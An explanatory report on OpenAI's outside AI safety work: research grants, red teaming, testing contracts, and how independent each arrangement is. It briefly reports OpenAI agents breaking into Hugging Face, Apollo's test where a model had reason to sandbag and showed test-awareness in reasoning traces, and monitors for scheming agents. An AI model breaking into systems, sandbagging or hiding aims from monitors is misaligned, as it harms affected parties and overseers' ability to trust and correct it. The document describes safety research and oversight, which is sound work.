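# OpenAI's outside safety work: research grants, the Red Teaming Network and research partnerships

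## What outside safety work has OpenAI supported, and how can its independence be judged?

OpenAI, the American company that develops ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models, has supported outside research on AI safety since 2022. This research covers both its own systems and those that may come later. Some researchers hold grants for projects they proposed themselves. OpenAI also engages chemists, lawyers and security specialists, sometimes for only a few hours a year, to look for dangerous behaviour in a model. Specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes in the United States and Britain, run evaluations using their own methods. OpenAI commonly describes such work as independent, but how independent it is depends on the terms, which vary considerably between programmes.

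### What the outsiders do

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The standard method at present is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This may stop working when a model is more capable than its supervisors. OpenAI's announcement of its *Superalignment Fast Grants* gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody can reliably judge as safe or unsafe to run. Research on that problem includes interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and attempts to use AI systems to help people check the output of other AI systems.

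In red teaming, people or other AI systems probe a model in a structured way to find harmful capabilities and failures. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a typical campaign, in which staff decide which risks matter most, choose testers with the right knowledge, give them a version of the model with instructions, and turn the findings into automatic tests for later models. For o1, a family of reasoning models from 2024, the testers tried jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and requests for help with planning real attacks. The findings go out of date because they describe one version of a model at one moment. They also depend on testers knowing enough to recognise a dangerous answer, which gets harder as the models improve.

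OpenAI reports much of this in system cards, which it publishes with its models and which describe the tests, the risks found and the safeguards added. The risk thresholds, such as High and Critical, come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on severe risks, which also sets the safeguards each level requires.

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could train it up to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI ran this expensive experiment itself and asked outside assessors to criticise the method. Their comments changed the final procedure, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For ChatGPT Agent and GPT‑5, OpenAI asked specialists to try biological scenarios of their own devising and score the uplift, meaning how much more a person can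 do with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet alone.

### Why a developer goes outside

The most obvious reason to involve outside experts is their expertise. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, OpenAI argued that any one employer would struggle to hire first-rate people in every subject relevant to AI safety. To evaluate biological risk, it had relied on outside biosecurity experts to help design the tasks, train the participants in safety and grade the results.

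Credibility is another reason for outside assessment, because a company that tests its own product has an interest in a good result. OpenAI describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation" and a way to build trust in its safeguards.

Recruitment is also a motive, though OpenAI talks about growing the field, not hiring. It used the Fast Grants to seek out people who had never worked on alignment. OpenAI (2026) announced the Safety Fellowship in April 2026. The fellowship pairs outside researchers with OpenAI mentors for nearly five months, which gives the company time to learn whom it might want to hire.

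The remaining pressure on OpenAI comes from governments. OpenAI (2025) cited its Red Teaming Network and its work with METR and Apollo in an update on voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. In November 2026 it began letting assessors from four organisations work inside the company. It linked the scheme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the move to political pressure after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face that summer.

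These motives require different arrangements. A developer that only lacks expertise can act on a private report, but one that wants to persuade customers or legislators needs outsiders who publish under their own names and are free to report unfavorable findings.

### Four kinds of support

OpenAI's research grants provide money or API credits (prepaid use of its models through a programming interface) to people who carry out a project and report on it. OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funded the $10 million Fast Grants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI also set aside $1 million for cybersecurity defence work, in increments of $10,000, as cash or credits. In February 2026 it shifted that programme's focus to wide use of its models by defenders and promised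 $10 million in credits, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. Safety fellows get $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, according to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026).

Some of OpenAI's funding passes through another body. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the largest such gift, $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. Business Today (2026) dates that gift to 19 February. A further $2 million went to a research network on AI and children in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

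OpenAI pays individual experts to test its models, which is a looser relationship than funding projects. In 2023 it recruited specialists for its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool it could call on to test particular models. It paid them by the project and usually required confidentiality.

Contracts with testing organisations bring in a whole team with its own methods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the organisations that tested its models. It also said that outside assessors of o3 had received both early versions and the final release candidates. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a scheme that extends outside testing to work on the company's premises by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

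In a partnership, OpenAI provides access to models and announces no payment. Examples include its biology study with Los Alamos National Laboratory and its voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI, which OpenAI described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, researchers could apply to try models before release. OpenAI also reported that in 2025 it and its rival Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models.

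The line between a contract and a partnership is not sharp. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, and some decline.

| Programme | Start | Sum announced | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of DALL·E 2, an image generator | Early 2022 | None | Expert testing |
| Evaluations by testing organisations, from GPT‑4 onwards | March 2023 | None | Testing contracts |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | May 2023 | $1 million | Research grants |
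| Cybersecurity Grant Program | June 2023 | $1 million in cash or API credits | Research grants |
| Red Teaming Network | September 2023 | None | Paid expert testing |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million, with Eric Schmidt | Research grants |
| Biology study with Los Alamos | July 2024 | None | Partnership |
| Testing by US and UK government institutes | 2024 | None | Partnership |
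| Early access for safety testing | December 2024 | None | Partnership |
| Mutual testing with Anthropic | Summer 2025 | None | Partnership |
| Expanded cybersecurity programme | February 2026 | $10 million in API credits | Credits for defenders |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | $7.5 million | Research grants, through UK AISI |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 2026 | No total | Research grants |
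| Research network on AI and children | November 2026 | $2 million | Research grants, through a coalition |
| Embedded assessments | November 2026 | None | Testing contracts |

Adding the sums together does not give a meaningful total, because credits buy only OpenAI's products at OpenAI's prices. The cybersecurity credits of 2026 are also mainly for using the models for defence, which need not involve research.

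### Five tests of independence

A study can be independent of its sponsor in some respects but not others. Judging its independence means asking who chose the research question, who paid for the work and could stop paying, what access the researchers had, who could hold back publication, and whether the work would have happened without the sponsor.

In an invented case, a university toxicologist wants to know whether a chatbot is more help than a web search to untrained people planning how to make a poison. OpenAI gives her a grant in two instalments, the second payable after a progress report. She uses the public version of the model, and she may publish without showing OpenAI a draft. A science foundation had already offered to pay for a smaller version of the study.

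She chose the question, so she passes easily on that point. Real programmes differ in how much control OpenAI has over what is studied. In red-teaming campaigns, OpenAI staff set the first priorities, which outside testers may later refine or widen. For the Alignment Project, OpenAI stated that its money would not influence the selection of projects. Democratic Inputs fell in between. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), applicants could pick from OpenAI's list of policy questions or write their own, and a joint committee of employees and outside experts chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications. A sponsor can also influence research by ruling out certain work. OpenAI refused to consider projects on offensive security, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) reserved the company's right to reject any proposal.

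A sponsor that pays a grant in instalments could find fault with a progress report and withhold the next payment because it disliked the findings. OpenAI has a rule that no payment to an assessor depends on the result. The rule doesn't cover future contracts, which an organisation with salaries to pay will have in mind. Having more funders makes a project less dependent on any one of them. OpenAI's gift makes up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and the UK AI Security Institute lists several governments, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the other backers.

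Her study is weakest on access. If the public model refuses to answer, she cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. To find out, she would need a "helpful-only" model, one that OpenAI has trained to answer any request, however harmful. For other questions, she would also need the model's reasoning traces, the record of its intermediate steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from Apollo's work on GPT‑5.5. Apollo set up a test in which the model had a reason to underperform on purpose, but it still answered correctly. The reasoning traces, however, showed clear signs in 52 per cent of the samples that the model suspected a test, so the answers alone would have been more reassuring than the evidence justified.

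The embedded assessors of November 2026 get even deeper access, including to unreleased models, training data and some staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and can mostly talk only to pre-approved employees. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

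Many outside researchers have to accept publication review, a funder's or developer's right to see, delay, edit or block a report before it appears. A sponsor that can only remove trade secrets has less power than one that must approve the whole text. The contract terms that OpenAI released require its written approval, which it says it uses to protect confidential information and check facts. METR and Apollo have both published reports after such a review. Apollo's terms as an embedded assessor give OpenAI less control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and let Apollo explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Research teams in the network on AI and children are promised more freedom. EconoTimes reports that they keep control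 of their conclusions and that negative findings will be published.

Research is additional if it would not have been done without the money or access in question. In the toxicologist's case, only the extra participants count as additional, because the foundation would have paid for the smaller study anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept its money, so whether research was additional is usually an estimate. For the Alignment Project, there is some evidence to base the estimate on. OpenAI described its gift as paying for more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted, and a project that missed the round could not count on another soon, because a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Another funder might still have paid for the work. In contract testing, outsiders may do work that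 OpenAI's own staff would otherwise have done. The contract may then add an outside perspective, but not an additional test.

Suppose OpenAI now asks the same toxicologist to run the same experiment, for a fee, on an unreleased model without safeguards. She now passes on access and on whether the work would have happened anyway, where she fell short before, because no foundation has the model and so none could have paid for the study. But she fails on the choice of question, which OpenAI made, and on publication, which needs its approval. She had passed both outright with the grant. She is also worse placed on money than she was then, because OpenAI is her only possible sponsor. Under OpenAI's contract terms, the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, so she would need permission to describe the results that made the second study worth doing.

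## What did the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants pay for?

Researchers proposed their own projects for the Superalignment Fast Grants, as with the toxicologist's grant. The programme came from the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within ten years and wanted outside researchers to start on the problem too.

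### The call for applications

OpenAI announced the grants in December 2023, alongside the team's first paper. Academic laboratories, non-profit organisations and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Projects were to last one or two years, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Students who needed more computing power could apply for an ordinary grant. OpenAI set a deadline of 18 February 2024 and did not require previous experience in alignment.

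OpenAI had meant some of the money for prizes. Burns (2023), a member of the team, mentioned more than $2 million in prizes in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk he gave a few days before the announcement. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants. Grants are more useful to students and newcomers because they pay in advance, while prizes pay only for work that has already succeeded and so suit people who have a salary and access to computers. But to award a grant, the funder has to judge a plan instead of a result.

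### What OpenAI wanted studied

The first topic on OpenAI's list was weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of the team's own paper. Nobody had a superhuman model yet, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one. They trained the large model on the small model's answers, including its mistakes, to see whether it would copy the small model or outperform it.

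Suppose the small model answers 60 per cent of a set of questions correctly, and the large model would reach 90 per cent if researchers trained it on the right answers. After training on the small model's answers, it reaches 75 per cent. It has then made up half of the gap, a fraction that OpenAI's researchers call the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

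A score of 0 means the large model only matched its teacher, and 1 means the faulty teaching didn't reduce its performance at all. In the team's experiments on language tasks, GPT‑4 learned from a model at about the level of GPT‑2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. With some changes to the training method, it usually performed at a level between GPT‑3 and GPT‑3.5, well above its teacher but below what GPT‑4 can do.

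OpenAI acknowledged that the comparison with human supervisors is imperfect. Its account of the work, reprinted in AI Singapore's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), lists fixing the "disanalogies" as a task for future research, and OpenAI released its code so that others could start right away. One difference is that a future model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may imitate human mistakes much more easily than GPT‑4 imitated those of GPT‑2. If so, the experiments' results are too optimistic.

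Interpretability was another priority, and OpenAI asked whether researchers could build a lie detector for AI. In a simple version, they might ask a model a thousand questions they know the answers to and tell it to lie on half of them. They would record the model's internal activity each time, look for a pattern that separates the lies from the honest answers, and test the resulting detector on new questions. It is hard to tell what the detector responds to. If it responds only to the instruction to lie, it will miss a model that gives false answers without being told to.

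OpenAI also wanted work on scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people check what other AI systems produce. In the million lines of code, a second model might point to forty lines that send users' passwords to an unknown address, few enough for a human reviewer to check. Researchers can test whether this helps by planting faults in a program and counting how many of them reviewers find with and without the assistant. The method fails if the assistant misses the same faults as the model that wrote the code, which is quite likely when one company has trained both in the same way.

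Applicants could also choose from several smaller topics, including chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether the reasoning a model writes down is what produced its answer) and adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail). OpenAI said it would consider other directions too.

Even so, OpenAI strongly influenced the subject matter. It launched the grants partly to get more people working on weak-to-strong generalization, and several researchers who wrote the team's paper on it, including Burns and the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, contributed to the call. Applicants wrote their own proposals, but OpenAI advised them to explain why their work mattered for aligning artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system as capable as a person. Researchers who thought such a system far-fetched, or who wanted to study the harm done by existing chatbots,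 had little reason to apply.

### The conditions

OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline. It aimed to pay provisional winners within a month of notifying them, after some checks and a signed agreement. On that timetable, grantees would have had their money by about mid-April 2024.

In return, OpenAI asked grantees for a brief progress email every quarter and a final write-up, which could be the finished paper. It also expected them to make their results public. These reporting rules don't require grantees to get OpenAI's approval for drafts, so they are much lighter than the publication review in its contracts with testing organisations.

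OpenAI also published a sample contract and offered to negotiate different terms, especially with universities, so any particular recipient could have agreed to terms that do not appear in the general rules. Funding to universities would generally count as a gift. At a university, a gift normally gives the donor no rights over the results, whereas a research contract may do so, which makes a gift one of the least restrictive forms of company funding.

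OpenAI kept more control over some of the longer grants, because it could pay them in yearly instalments after what it called a "lightweight review" of progress. Researchers on those grants faced the same problem as the toxicologist waiting for her second instalment. The danger is probably smaller for them, because a disappointing result about weak-to-strong training does OpenAI much less harm than a finding that one of its products helps people make poison.

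Universities usually take part of a grant for overheads such as buildings and administration. OpenAI limited this to 10 per cent of a project's direct costs, so a $200,000 grant would leave at least $181,818 for research. At an overhead rate of 50 per cent, it would leave only $133,333. OpenAI hoped to pay student fellows their computing money directly, rather than through their universities, so that they could decide how to use it.

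OpenAI also invited grantees to an online chat group with its own researchers and others in the field, and planned office hours where they could discuss their work. The call did not offer access to unreleased models or to the inner workings of GPT‑4. This mattered most for interpretability, because researchers cannot examine a model's internal activity through a chat window or a programming interface. The grants could pay for new interpretability methods, but researchers had to develop them on models whose developers had published them in full.

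### Who paid

OpenAI did not say how much Eric Schmidt contributed. Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, a summary of TechCrunch's coverage, describes the amount only as "a portion".

Schmidt may have given half of the $10 million, judging by the accounts of OpenAI's charity. This is the non-profit organisation that OpenAI began as, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and it still governs the business. According to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), the charity received $5,023,159 in contributions in the year of the announcement, compared with $1,611 the year before. In 2024 contributions fell back to $4,433. A gift of $5 million from Schmidt would explain the rise, but this is only an inference from the size and timing of the payments. The money may have come from someone else, and Schmidt may have paid some of his share without going through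 the charity.

The charity also paid many of the grants. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024) lists 14 payments for superalignment research to 13 American institutions, totalling $4,927,000. One payment, $200,000 to the University of Virginia, matches a Fast Grant the university announced, so these payments were evidently part of the programme.

| Recipient | Paid in 2024 |
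|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two payments) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
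| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

This accounts for almost half of the announced sum. The rest is harder to trace. The charity reported no substantial grants to foreign institutions or to individuals in 2024, yet the University of Oxford won a grant, and OpenAI had planned to pay students at least some of their money directly. Schmidt or another part of OpenAI may have made those payments, or the charity may have made them in a different year.

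The money for this half of the programme came from the charity, possibly with Schmidt's help, while OpenAI chose the projects. The charity's accounts for 2024 show no gifts from OpenAI's commercial companies. Its income that year was only $691,271, and it gave away $7.6 million to all causes, so it was mainly spending its savings.

### How many people won

According to the University of Virginia, OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or 1.9 per cent. Oxford also put the success rate below 2 per cent. Project grants started at $100,000, so the $10 million budget allowed at most 100 awards.

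Fifty awards from $10 million would average $200,000. The 14 payments in the table average about $352,000, which would leave roughly $141,000 for each of the other 36 winners. That is close to the value of a student fellowship, so students may have won many of the remaining awards. Cornell and Pennsylvania each received exactly $150,000, which may also have been for fellowships. The estimate is rough because some payments may have been the first of several instalments, and it is unclear whether the former prize money was part of the $10 million or additional to it.

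Every payment in the table was less than half of the $2 million maximum. OpenAI seems to have preferred many modest projects to a few large ones, which makes sense for a programme meant to bring in new people. A $200,000 grant might support one or two doctoral students and some computing for a couple of years, but it would not be enough to set up a new laboratory.

OpenAI turned down 2,650 proposals, so demand for the money clearly exceeded what it could meet. But we can't infer from this how much of the funded research happened only because of the grants. Such a difficult competition favours applicants with strong records, who are also the most likely to find another funder. Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, which have many other sponsors, received nearly two-fifths of the money in the table. The case that the grants led to extra research is stronger for the students. Someone who has not yet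 settled on a thesis topic may well choose alignment because a fellowship will pay for it, and may then stay in the field for years.

### What the money was for

At Virginia, the grant went to Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science, for research on training models with imperfect data. Meng planned to test ways of helping a model pick out the important information when human supervisors leave gaps, contradict one another or get things wrong. This is close to OpenAI's problem of training a strong model with a weak teacher. He also wanted to find out how training should change as knowledge changes, so that models do not keep repeating outdated beliefs.

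The rest of Meng's project compares training data from people with data from AI systems. If the AI data were just as good, developers could supervise new models with much less human labour. But they would also be relying on one AI system to pass on human intentions to another, and any error in the first could spread to the second without a person noticing.

Safety and performance are hard to separate in work like this, because a method for learning well from poor data makes a model both more accurate and easier to supervise. Meng said that his team was looking "beyond advancing AI capabilities" to keeping systems in line with human values. OpenAI sells AI models and would benefit from either improvement. Its competitors would benefit too, provided the results are public, which is some reason to see the grant as more than cheap product development.

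The Oxford project is on interpretability. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the grant funds the doctoral research of Constantin Venhoff, whose research agenda formed the core of the proposal. Philip Torr, an engineering professor with a research chair in computer vision, leads the project and co-supervises Venhoff with Christian Schroeder de Witt.

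The team planned to use mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal parts of a model that produce a particular behavior. To study how a model adds two numbers, for example, a researcher might find the components that are active during the sum, switch one off and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that component probably plays some part in the calculation. Explaining a long chain of reasoning this way is far harder, and explaining a superhuman model's reasoning would be harder still.

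Venhoff's case is good evidence that grantees chose their own questions. OpenAI had put interpretability on its list, but a student devised the research agenda and two academics supervised it. OpenAI gives much less freedom to the experts it hires to test a particular model.

Both universities were describing research that had barely begun, and universities announce grants mainly to celebrate winning them. Their accounts show what the researchers planned to do but give little evidence of whether it worked. OpenAI let grantees publish wherever they liked, so a reader can connect a later paper with the programme only if its authors mention the grant. Even then, the grant may have paid for anything from the whole project to a few months of one student's salary.

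### After the Superalignment team

OpenAI disbanded the team behind the programme in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had both left. Oxford announced its grant six months later, in November. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2024), reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to this, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike had complained publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which supports their account.

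One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant a fifth of the computing power each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The grants were a firmer commitment because OpenAI had announced a sum in dollars. Its charity also had to report its grants to the tax authorities, so outsiders can confirm that at least $4.9 million reached researchers. They have no comparable way to check whether the team received the computing power it was promised.

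If OpenAI kept to its timetable, the team probably ended too late to affect most of the first payments. Recipients on yearly instalments were more exposed than those who already had all their money, because OpenAI still had to review their progress and the people best placed to do it had left or changed jobs. Grantees also stood to lose some of the contact with OpenAI's alignment researchers that the programme had offered, since Leike and others had moved on.

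OpenAI's priorities were also changing. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticism with a statement on safety. Kahn read it as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. Contracts with red teamers and testing organisations fitted that emphasis better than the Fast Grants, which had been for research on future systems.

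OpenAI had said the student fellowship would last one year "in the first instance" and hoped to continue it if it went well. In 2026 OpenAI supported outside alignment research in other ways, through the Safety Fellowship and its gift to the Alignment Project, for which the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants.

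## What other outside research has OpenAI funded, and who chose it?

OpenAI itself picked the winners of the Fast Grants and of smaller programmes on democratic input to AI, agentic systems and mental health. It also selected the fellows for the Safety Fellowship that began in September 2026. OpenAI has also contributed to two shared funds that other organisations manage. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that OpenAI founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, runs the AI Safety Fund.

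| Programme | Who chose the projects | Applications | Projects funded | Size of each grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs to AI | OpenAI employees and outside experts | Nearly 1,000 | 10 | $100,000 |
| AI and mental health | OpenAI's own panel | More than 1,000 | Not announced | $5,000 to $100,000 |
| Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Not announced | Not announced | Up to about $150,000, including computing |
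| AI Safety Fund, second round | Frontier Model Forum | More than 100 | 11 | About $450,000 on average |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI, with expert reviewers | More than 800 | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million |

The choice matters because nobody ever sees the results of the studies that a funder turned down.

### OpenAI's smaller grants

In the Democratic Inputs programme of 2023, outside experts and OpenAI employees together chose which teams to fund. A winning team might gather a few hundred people, ask them when a chatbot should give medical advice, and look for rules that both enthusiasts and sceptics could accept. OpenAI did not commit to adopting what the public decided.

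OpenAI also offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on agentic systems, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. An agentic system might book a whole trip, where an ordinary chatbot would only suggest an itinerary. The smallest grants would cover a month or two of a researcher's salary.

OpenAI judged proposals for its mental health grants internally. In December 2025, it offered up to $2 million and announced in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) that a panel of "internal researchers and experts" would review them. Applicants had less than three weeks to apply. OpenAI (2025) limited each grant to $100,000 and said that the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, rather than the OpenAI Foundation, would pay.

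The company had a direct interest in the subject. It faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or caused delusions in people with no earlier mental illness, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. OpenAI suggested nine topics, including how therapists use AI tools, how chatbots should talk to grieving people, and whether safeguards still work when users write in slang. None was about whether chatbots can bring on or worsen mental illness. But applicants could propose other topics, and OpenAI said it wanted research on risks as well as benefits.

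Suppose the panel receives one proposal from a linguist and another from a psychiatrist. The linguist would collect the slang teenagers use for self-harm, so that OpenAI can catch messages its filters now miss. The psychiatrist would follow several hundred new chatbot users for a year to see whether any develop delusions. OpenAI could use the linguist's results almost immediately. The psychiatrist's study would probably cost more than $100,000, and its results might be used as evidence in court. The panel could prefer the linguist's proposal for good scientific reasons and still leave the question in the lawsuits unanswered.

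OpenAI asked for work that could inform both its own safety efforts and the wider field, and its examples of useful results included datasets and scoring guides. Much of this would help OpenAI improve ChatGPT, which makes the programme partly an extension of the company's own work. That is no reason to refuse the money, since users benefit from a safer chatbot.

In January 2026 OpenAI reported more than 1,000 entries and said it had notified the winners, but did not name them. If every grant were the maximum, $2 million would pay for 20 projects. At an average of $50,000, it would pay for 40, or at most 4 per cent of the entries.

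OpenAI has also paid outsiders to examine its policy proposals. In August 2026 it gave grants to 14 projects on economic opportunity and society's resilience to AI (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). OpenAI supplied the starting point, inviting recipients to test, challenge and build on ideas it had published in April.

### The Safety Fellowship

The Safety Fellowship is more generous to each researcher. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, just under 21 weeks, so the weekly stipend totals about $79,000. Computing support could be worth up to about $70,000 more, which would bring the total close to the $150,000 that a Fast Grants student fellow received for a whole year.

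OpenAI invited applications from social scientists and security specialists as well as computer scientists, and put research ability ahead of formal qualifications. Its priority areas included safety evaluation, privacy, oversight of agents and the most severe kinds of misuse. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, California. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes Constellation as a non-profit that supports AI safety research. By the end of the fellowship, each fellow must produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models).

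The fellows' freedom to choose their own questions will depend a good deal on their OpenAI mentors. OpenAI staff also mentor fellows at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, where most of those they supervise work on projects that fit the mentors' ongoing research, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*. If the Safety Fellowship follows the same pattern, many projects will start from questions that OpenAI was already studying. This may well be the best way for a newcomer to learn, because mentors can help most with problems they know, but it also makes fellows less likely to explore directions that OpenAI has overlooked.

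Fellows get API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. A fellow who studies the oversight of agents could, for example, give a public model a routine task in a simulated office, leave the payroll file unlocked, and test whether a second model raises the alarm when the agent opens it. But she could not find out whether OpenAI's own monitoring would have caught the agent, or repeat the test on a model that OpenAI is still training. She has less access than the assessors whom OpenAI let into the company that November.

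OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by 25 July but seems not to have published their names or projects. Until it does, or the first papers appear, outsiders can't judge how closely the fellows' questions follow OpenAI's own.

Critics objected to the fellowship on the day OpenAI announced it, 6 April 2026. Hours earlier, *The New Yorker* had published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into OpenAI's treatment of safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the journalists reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which concerns the risk that AI could destroy humanity, an OpenAI representative answered, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a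 thing." Farrow pointed out the timing of the fellowship on social media. OpenAI had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims when The Next Web published its article.

The timing alone doesn't prove much. OpenAI could hardly have arranged mentors, an application process and desks in Berkeley in one morning, so it must have planned the fellowship before the article appeared. But it could have picked the announcement date to soften bad publicity, since the journalists had already approached the company and it probably knew an article was coming.

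The Next Web also raised a more serious concern, whether outside fellows can make up for the loss of safety staff. After the Superalignment team, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Employees can examine a model before release and argue with the managers who want to release it, but a fellow who sees only public models cannot. Fellows can do research that no OpenAI team had time for, and they may be more willing to criticise the company than some employees are, though a fellow who hopes for a job there may be just as reluctant.

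### The AI Safety Fund

The four companies behind the Frontier Model Forum set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including the Packard and McGovern foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund had more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. OpenAI's charity gave $1 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That is about a tenth of the announced total.

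At first the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund, which kept the developers at some distance from it. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Outside researchers now apply to the Forum, an association of the companies whose models many of them want to test.

Granted AI, a directory of grants, dates the fund's two rounds to November 2024 and December 2025. The fund changed managers during the second round. Meridian was in charge when the calls for proposals began in late 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum had taken over by the time it announced the results. The Forum described the review as rigorous but did not name the reviewers in its announcement. It gave more than $5 million to 11 of over 100 applicants. The average grant was more than twice the size of the average Fast Grant, and applicants were roughly five times as likely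 to be funded.

The calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content (AI-generated text, images or sound). Some projects measure uplift, which is how much AI improves people's performance. Morgan State University, for example, is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

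Apollo Research received money to build "black box" monitors for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its users. A black-box monitor checks only what an agent writes and does, not its internal activity. For instance, it might flag an agent that reported deleting a file it had copied elsewhere. Researchers can build such a monitor without special access and use it on any company's models. But it would miss a plan that leaves no trace in the agent's output.

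Projects like these could embarrass the companies paying for them, which is evidence that the Forum doesn't fund only harmless work. But judging by their titles, all 11 projects study AI systems or the people using them, not the developers. A proposal to check whether AI companies keep their safety promises would have been hard to fit into any of the four subjects.

The remaining money will go to what the Forum calls "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent obstacles in AI safety and security. This gives the Forum more control over what is studied than an open call would.

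### The Alignment Project

OpenAI had far less influence over the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities that did not yet include OpenAI. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how AISI selected the projects.

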